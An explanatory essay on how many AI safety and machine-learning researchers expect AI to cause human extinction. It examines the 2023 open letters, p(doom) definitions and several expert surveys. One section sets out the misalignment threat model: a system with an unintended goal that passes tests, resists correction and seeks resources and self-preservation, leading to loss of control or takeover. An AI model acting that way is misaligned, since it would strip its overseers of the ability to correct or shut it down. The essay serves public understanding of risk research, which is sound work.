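# Do AI safety researchers expect AI to kill everyone within years? The 2023 debate and the evidence since

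## What the 2023 debate was about and what the numbers measure

AI safety is the field of technical and policy work that tries to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field have said publicly that they expect AI to kill everyone, including themselves, before today's small children reach adulthood. Others sound much the same in a headline but believe something weaker, that the chance of catastrophe is, say, one in ten, which is intolerable when every human life is at stake. The question is which of these views AI safety researchers hold.

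Machine-learning researchers publish research on AI methods, whatever their view of the risk. AI safety researchers work to reduce severe risks from AI. Some people do both, but most machine-learning researchers do not work on safety, so the larger group's opinions are weak evidence of what safety researchers think.

### How the question reached the public

People have worried about machines taking control for about as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect this at some stage. For most of the time since, the discussion stayed among a few academics, science-fiction readers and, later, members of online forums. Then, on 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more) that scored highly on exams written for people.

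The first organised response came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and reached the news a week later. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The worries listed in the letter are propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and its last paragraph is about the flourishing future that humanity could have with AI.

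Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on controlling superhuman AI for about two decades. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. He also wrote that many researchers steeped in these issues shared his expectation, and that more of the people building the systems would admit such fears in private than in public. He gave no count of these people, no percentage and no year. The closest he came to a date was a passage about a child, Nina, whose first lost tooth his partner had emailed him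 about. He described the grief of "thinking she's not going to get a chance to grow up". For many readers, this was the first sign that people in the field might expect to die early, and were not just warning of a danger.

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had recently cut his estimate of how long general-purpose AI would take to arrive from 20–50 years to 20 years or less. His departure made it harder to dismiss the subject as a concern of outsiders.

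Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, the most widely quoted document of the year. The statement is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be among the world's priorities, along with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

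### What a signature meant

The sentence mentions extinction but gives no probability or date. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter because it could draw broader agreement. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said that saying little was essential to getting such an impressive list of signatories, since every further claim would lose somebody. Another pointed out that the signatories had still stopped just short of acknowledging a nontrivial probability of extinction.

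The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That wording compares the sizes of the two risks, but the statement the signatories had signed compared priorities.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and then explained within days, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety's list as it stood on 31 May includes both Schneier and Yudkowsky, who expected everyone to die. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many experts expect extinction.

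Dates are as much of a problem as probabilities. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) asked whether the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us all out. If so, they argued, the executives who had signed should shut down their data centres at once. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was a way off and would need a significant scientific advance, and Schneier agreed. But nobody in this exchange had asked the signatories, and inferring their views from their conduct was shaky. Yudkowsky had explained the same conduct differently two months earlier. He said that researchers who foresee catastrophe keep working because they believe others would carry on without them.

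### Why AI might cause a catastrophe at all

The concern begins with how developers make these systems. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they understand only a small part of its inner workings. Alignment is the task of making such a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Training can fail at this without anyone noticing, because a system with an unintended goal may behave just as well in tests as one with the right goal. People can find and correct the fault in a weak system, but they may not be able to if the system is better than they are at planning, programming and persuasion. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction. People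 might die because they are in its way, even if the system has no malice toward them.

Critics dispute almost every step of this. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody programs it in. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts: loss of control, and deliberate human use of very capable AI, for instance to create biological weapons. Scribner also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, so the fear is mainly about later systems.

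### What a p(doom) has to specify

In mathematics, P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, whose members often attach probabilities to their beliefs. The term remained a shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among them and some AI researchers until reporters began using it in 2023.

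A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It expresses a degree of belief and, unlike an insurer's mortality table, can't be checked against past cases, because there are none. Hinton, who has given such numbers himself, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers one "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. He has given two at once, a lower one that allows for his colleagues' opinions and a higher one based on his judgement alone. Other critics think people use the number mostly to show that they belong to the group that takes the subject seriously. These are reasons to ignore the difference between 10% and 13%, but not the difference between 2% and 90%.

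Two people who both answer "20%" may be answering different questions. To compare their answers, we need to know at least what event each person had in mind, over what period, and under what assumed conditions.

A person's p(doom) depends partly on which event they count as doom. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, which people may survive, perhaps comfortably. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, which may or may not kill people. *Existential catastrophe* is the broadest term, covering extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment. A broader event is always at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, so a speaker can raise their p(doom) considerably by defining doom more broadly. A researcher who mainly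 fears disempowerment may have a very high p(doom) and still expect to live a normal lifespan. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put about 50% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. Newspapers reported the 50% figure.

The *horizon* is the period that the probability covers, such as ten years, the time until 2100, or all time. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade means a risk of about 1% a year, while a 10% chance within a century means about 0.1% a year. The first therefore implies about ten times as much risk over the next few years. Many speakers don't give a horizon, but when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, he specified the next ten years.

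Then there is the *condition*, meaning whatever the speaker assumes before giving the number. A common one is "if someone builds AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work humans can, though definitions vary. Take a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 40% if AGI arrives, and the chance that it arrives before 2100 at 50%. If only AGI could cause the extinction and the deaths would follow soon after its arrival, the unconditional chance of extinction before 2100 is

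0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

The researcher can truthfully give either figure. Other conditions concern human effort, such as "if nobody does anything more to prevent it", and these can also raise an estimate well above what the speaker actually expects.

Yudkowsky's TIME article is an example of a conditional prediction that readers can easily mistake for an unconditional one. He claimed that everyone would die *if* somebody built superhuman AI under present conditions, and he proposed a way to stop that. He stated the unconditional belief only in a note he added two days later, where he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and so "I expect that we all die."

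### Three beliefs that sound alike

With those distinctions in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that press coverage tends to run together.

The *small-chance claim* is that catastrophe is less likely than not, but likely enough to demand action given the stakes. People who make this claim are not predicting catastrophe, just as people who insure a house are not predicting that it will burn down. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction carries the same expected number of deaths as the certain loss of 80 million people, even without counting future generations. One can dispute the 1%, or the practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

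*Near-certain doom* is the claim that AI has about a 90% or higher chance of killing everyone unless people stop its development.

*Expecting to die within years* means thinking it more likely than not that AI will kill you within about ten years. This depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives and how dangerous it is. The four people in the table are invented. For simplicity, each believes that superhuman AI is the only threat and that it would kill people soon after someone builds it, if at all.

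| Person | Chance that someone builds superhuman AI within ten years | Chance that it then kills everyone | Chance of dying from it within ten years | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 10% | 5% | Small-chance claim only |
| Ben | 30% | 95% | about 29% | Near-certain doom, but no expectation of dying within years |
| Chloe | 90% | 65% | about 59% | Expects to die within years, without near-certain doom |
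| David | 80% | 95% | 76% | Near-certain doom, and expects to die within years |

Observers misread Ben most often. He can agree with Yudkowsky about what happens if anyone builds superhuman AI and still save for retirement, because he thinks it is probably decades away. He might also hold the small-chance claim. If he gives governments a 60% chance of stopping development for good, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if they fail, his overall probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, which is less likely than not. Chloe would reject the certainty of the most pessimistic writers, but she expects to die before she turns 50.

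By contrast, the small-chance claim is almost incompatible with expecting to die early because of AI. A person who thinks AI will probably kill them in the next decade can hold the claim only if they expect a disaster that humanity recovers from, such as a war or an engineered epidemic.

### Medians, means and the number that answers the question

Reports of what a whole group believes usually give an average, and the choice of average can change the story. Suppose that five researchers state the following probabilities of extinction by 2100:

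1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 92%.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 120 divided by 5, or 24%. Both are correct. If the most pessimistic of the five lowers their answer to 42%, the mean drops to 14% and the median does not change. A few very high answers can pull the mean far above what a typical member of the group thinks, while the median does not show that those answers exist.

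Neither average shows how many people expect the catastrophe. A mean of 24% could come from these five, one of whom thinks extinction almost certain, or from five people who all said 24%, none of whom expects it. The number who think extinction more likely than not is the number of answers above 50%, which is one in the first group and none in the second. That one person's answer covers the years to 2100, so finding out whether they expect extinction within ten years would take a separate question.

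## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The most quoted numbers about AI and extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which first surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. Probably no more than one in ten respondents work on safety, but the surveys show how common serious pessimism is in the wider field and put a rough upper limit on how many researchers in it expect to die from AI within years.

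### How AI Impacts asked

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. In the first two rounds she invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 people answered in 2022. For the 2023 round, she and her colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked. The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

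Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". The 2023 respondents answered only seven months after GPT-4 was released.

The team gave each person a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey short and to compare different wordings. Everyone received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

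Near the end, each person also received one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces in full. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In one, the cause is "future AI advances". In another, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In the third, it is again "future AI advances", but with the time limit "within the next 100 years". In the table, the standard deviation measures how widely the answers scatter around the mean.

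| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | not reported |

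The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 38% on the long-run question and between 41% and 51% on the direct questions, and it was highest for the loss-of-control wording. The 2022 results were similar, with medians of 5% and 10% on the two direct questions asked then, though only 149 and 162 people answered them.

Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances might cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 points higher than those asked about AI advances in general. The survey assigned the wordings at random, and the gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably a framing effect, with the named mechanism making a catastrophe easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two points.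 Either respondents think nearly all the danger falls within that period, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

On the long-run question, the mean probability for the worst category was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the direct questions. One would expect it to be higher, because the long-run question assumes very powerful AI and its worst category covers extinction and anything comparably bad. People seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

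Grace and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies, the most glaring of which concerns dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every *occupation* until 2116, though these are nearly the same event. That 69-year gap is a reason not to make much of the difference between 5% and 10% in the extinction figures.

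### What a median of 5% means

A median of 5% means that the middle answer was a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against misreading it as the share of researchers who expect extinction. The median could be 5% if no researchers thought extinction likely, or if two fifths of them did.

Headlines in January 2024 also simplified the result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they all gave some version of the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording presents the median answer as a common opinion and leaves out disempowerment.

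Respondents disagreed. On the general question about AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Because the median was 5%, the lower end of that range was between 0% and 5%, and the upper end was between 19% and 24%. So about a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at roughly 20% or more, while half put it at 5% or less. A minority of high answers raised the mean to three times the median.

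Of the respondents, 42% gave the worst long-run outcome less than a 5% chance. Some of them answered 0%, though at most 36% of all respondents could have done so, because 64% gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a chance above zero. Grace suspects that many of the answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. One respondent in ten gave the worst outcome a chance of 25% or more.

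Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the share of respondents who put at least 50% on the extremely bad outcome rose from 3% to 9%, according to AI Impacts. In 2023 the mean for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers therefore came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it, at least by this measure. In 2023, respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, which suggests that the survey's larger pool accounted for little of the change.

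Most respondents have both hopes and fears, so labels like "optimist" and "doomer" describe them badly. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these people gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Seven in ten wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The typical respondent's view is therefore close to the small-chance claim, though many would put it less urgently than its best-known advocates do.

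### The criticisms, and Grace's replies

In October 2025 Grace used AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer the main objections to the survey. The most obvious is that 85% of the people contacted did not take part. If all of them would have given the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, the share of invited researchers who give it 5% or more would be under 9%, rather than the 58% found among respondents. Nobody believes this extreme case, but it can't be ruled out from the survey data alone, so the defence has to rest on indirect evidence.

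There is a fair amount of evidence about whether non-response biased Grace's survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for mailing lists as long as hers. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction appears only on the third. Grace's team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were each about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person on the list. People from Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave a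 higher median for extinction or disempowerment (10%), so the lower response rate would have pushed the results down.

Some people decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In the 2024 round, Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common such motives are.

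Skipped questions and dropouts also don't explain the median answer on extinction. Some people suspect that unworried researchers skipped the extinction questions or quit when they reached them, but they misunderstand the numbers in the table, which are small because the team showed each question to only some of the respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

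AI Impacts' links to the safety community are harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reports that critics see the influence of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources, in which AI risk has become a leading cause. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to the respondents to reduce bias. That may well be true of her motives, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection to the choice of questions, because people choose questions according to what they think is important.

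Researchers worried about extinction may be more eager to take the survey. Grace thinks they probably are, and says that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would be in that group. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about these impacts "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. Their median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%.

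Grace's argument defends the median well, but it does less to defend the high answers, which matter more to the question of who expects to die. Removing the highest tenth of the responses would barely change the median, but that tenth could include nearly everyone who answered above 50%. If safety researchers were overrepresented among the respondents, the effect would show up in these high answers.

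Other critics told Scientific American that the questions are too vague or that the wrong people answer them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The one version of the question that names a mechanism drew the highest estimates, so vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the others. Dietterich pointed out that some questions require people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The long-run question does require that assumption, but the three direct ones don't.

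Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey leaves out conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that it attracts junior people with less email to answer. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. But AI Impacts found that those who did respond hardly differed in their opinions, with 59% putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, against 58% of all respondents. Only time in the field seems to make some difference. The figure was 48% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their current area.

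Another concern is that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller. This became more credible after an experiment in which changing the answer format cut estimates of extinction risk almost a millionfold. Grace replies that someone who had a one-in-a-million risk in mind but felt obliged to give a whole-number percentage would write 0 or 1. Such a person seems unlikely to write 5%, let alone the 20% or 50% that many others gave.

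Grace largely agrees with her critics that the answers don't show how much of the probability refers to people dying. She put "extinction" and "disempowerment" into one question because she wanted to cover every outcome that would in effect be the end of humanity. AI Impacts reports some evidence that death accounts for a low share. A number of respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often express more concern about other things. The distinction hardly matters for most policy debates, but it matters a great deal for whether researchers expect to be killed, because the median respondent's probability of death can be at most 5% and could be 1%.

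### What divides the experts

Grace's surveys show how much researchers disagree, but not why. Severin Field tried to explain the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about one in ten replied. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical concepts. Field did not ask them for probabilities.

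The answers fell into two clusters. In one, people regard AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other cluster expect advanced systems to behave like agents that develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. A person's view of when humanity should build AGI went along with the rest: those who wanted it soon were much more likely to trust the off switch. (Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

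Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have held both views, since the percentages add up to more than 100. In addition, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so they cannot expect it to kill them in the next few years.

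Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic AI safety terms. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the term. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with nearly any goal to seek self-preservation and resources.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing this literature. People who knew a concept were less likely to hold the matching "tool" belief: 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could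 also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. And people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the sample agreed that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. For comparison, 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard term in the theory of machine learning.

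Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. The reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got that far, but one might have expected a larger shift if simple unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to concern.

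The sample also included a few safety researchers, most of them from Field's own fellowship programme. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. All of the safety group's averages are multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had seven members. That is far too few to represent the profession, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to infer safety researchers' views from a survey of other groups.

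### Worries and preferences

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team's summary for Responsible AI UK is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion doesn't follow from answers about what worries people *most*. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name disinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

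The open question is a better test of whether researchers think AI will probably kill them within ten years, because anyone who believed that would probably name it as their greatest worry. If existential threats are far from most researchers' minds, as the team reports, then few respondents can hold that belief. However, a low response rate weakens this evidence even more than it weakens Grace's, since only 4% responded, according to AI Impacts.

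Surveys of what researchers want are less direct evidence of what they expect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. These results don't show a clear shift towards caution, because the questions differed, a news article is a weaker source than the survey it describes, and AI was advancing much faster in 2026, so "slower" may have meant something else to the people who chose it. Researchers can also want a slowdown without expecting catastrophe, because of lost jobs or because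 a 3% chance of catastrophe seems too high.

### A ceiling on the expectation of dying soon

None of these surveys included a question about extinction within ten years, and the shortest horizon in Grace's direct questions is a century. In the combined forecast, high-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the typical respondent probably thought most of the danger was more than ten years away.

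The answers nonetheless limit how many respondents could have expected to die soon. Anyone who sees more than a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years must see at least that chance within 100 years, and at most a quarter of the answers to the 100-year question were above 25%. The long-run question gives a tighter limit. If only high-level machine intelligence could kill everyone, a person who expects extinction within ten years must give more than a 50% chance of an extremely bad outcome once such machines exist. Only one respondent in ten gave a chance of 25% or more.

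If their answers were consistent, no more than about a tenth of the machine-learning researchers who responded in late 2023 expected AI to wipe out humanity within years, and the true share was probably much smaller. This limit does not apply to safety researchers. Even if the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject were all safety researchers who expected this outcome, the overall results could look almost the same.

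## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Surveys of AI safety researchers have a few dozen respondents each, far fewer than the AI Impacts surveys, and none of those described here included a question about dying within ten years. They are still the most direct evidence of what people in the field believe, because they include people who would never give an estimate in public.

### Two surveys before the public debate

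In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and contacts passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people replied (about 38%), and Bensinger (2021) published their answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*.

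He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) that this would happen because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) that it would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Machine-learning researchers, answering a different question two years later, gave a median of 5%.

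The answers covered nearly the whole scale. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions despite being 94% sure that humans would build AGI. Another answered 98% and 96%. Much of the variation correlated with where people worked, as their answers about unintended behaviour show.

| Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | about 21% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 26% | about 28% |
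| No employer named | 35% | about 45% |
| Everyone | 30% | about 40% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so the figures for that group are rough, but their mean was nearly three times that of respondents who named another employer. Some of the 17 respondents who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI.

Bensinger had expected more pessimism than he found. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of an outcome close to the one in his question about too little research. Among the respondents from those organisations, 11 out of 19 (58%) did. He thought that the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. The result is a reason to be cautious about insiders' impressions of what their colleagues privately believe, including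 Yudkowsky's.

At least nine of the 44 respondents put the chance of a drastic loss through unintended behaviour above 50%. This count includes only people whose comments Bensinger quotes, and he noticed that respondents with high numbers commented more often. Even if none of the people who didn't respond would have agreed, those nine are 8% of everyone he contacted. So in 2021, a small but not negligible minority of safety researchers thought a catastrophe was more likely than not.

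Many of them were not talking about death. One person who answered 50% to both questions described a future of perfect virtual reality and drugs that make people happy, and listed among its dangers that everyone might end up taking the drugs. Another respondent who answered 50% included futures in which humanity misses out on what it could have achieved because nobody ever builds very advanced AI, and would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. The person at 98%, by contrast, mentioned "instant death". Bensinger said in the discussion afterwards that he would count losing a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while some readers took the term to mean losing nearly all of it.

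At about the same time, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including deliberate misuse. This should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's narrower questions, but the estimates were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

The mix of employers probably explains part of the difference. MIRI staff made up 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in Carlier and colleagues' survey. Given the gap in the table, that alone would move the mean by about eight points, or roughly half of the difference between 40% and 23%. The answer format and the person asking may also have mattered. Bensinger left a blank for a number, whereas Carlier and colleagues offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen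 options below 10% but only two above 90%. That list could easily have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and took the risk very seriously.

People may also adjust their answers to what they think their colleagues believe. One respondent to the survey by Carlier and colleagues recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to outcomes that reputable people would probably put at 10%. They gave the 65% anyway, but noticed that they had given lower estimates than usual of how soon powerful AI would arrive when talking to people likely to find high numbers off-putting. If this is common, surveys and public statements both understate how worried people are, public statements probably more so.

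Carlier and colleagues also asked about the risk of an existential catastrophe due to AI within just the next 50 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 12%. Spread evenly, a 5% risk over 50 years is about 1% per decade, and not all of that is a risk of death. The typical respondent was therefore far from expecting to die from AI. But these answers predate ChatGPT, and many people in the field have since come to expect AGI much sooner.

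### A company with a median of 80%

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, polled its own employees in April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, and published the results in May (Conjecture, 2023). Twenty-three people from different teams responded, and 22 answered each question. The questions closely followed AI Impacts' wording. The median estimate of the probability that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 70%. It was 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse. The means were 59% and 71%. Nobody gave less than 10% on either question, and three people gave more than 90% on the broader one.

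A few less worried respondents pulled the means below the medians, whereas in AI Impacts' surveys the means were above the medians. This is roughly what to expect at a small company that people join because they share its view of the danger, and where they discuss it every day. Some respondents may not have been researchers. The poll is good evidence of what Conjecture's staff believed, but not of what AI safety researchers in general believed.

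It is also one of the few cases in which a large share of a workplace may have expected to die within years. Eighteen employees estimated when AGI would arrive. Most said 2030 or 2035, and nobody's middle estimate was later than 2035, although the forecasting site whose definition they used showed 2031 and may have influenced them. Suppose that an employee put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and thought it would follow soon after AGI. To think it more likely than not within ten years, that person would have needed to put the chance of AGI by 2033 at more than 62.5%, since

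0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Someone whose middle estimate was 2030 might well have done so, but someone who said 2035 could not have. The 80% also includes outcomes that people survive, so the actual threshold was higher. This is easy to miss because the title of Conjecture's post refers only to the "probability of human extinction". The questions set no time limit, although Maris Sala, who ran the survey, suspected that respondents had this century in mind.

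### The Summit survey of 2026

The most useful recent survey took place in February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled attendees before the meeting. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, runs this small summit for leading figures in work on AI safety and other existential risks. Of those polled, 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Not all of them are researchers, but most presumably know the arguments about AI risk well.

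The respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median among machine-learning researchers. Answers in the twenties were the most common, with a smaller cluster at 50% and above that included nine people (15%) who said 70% or more.

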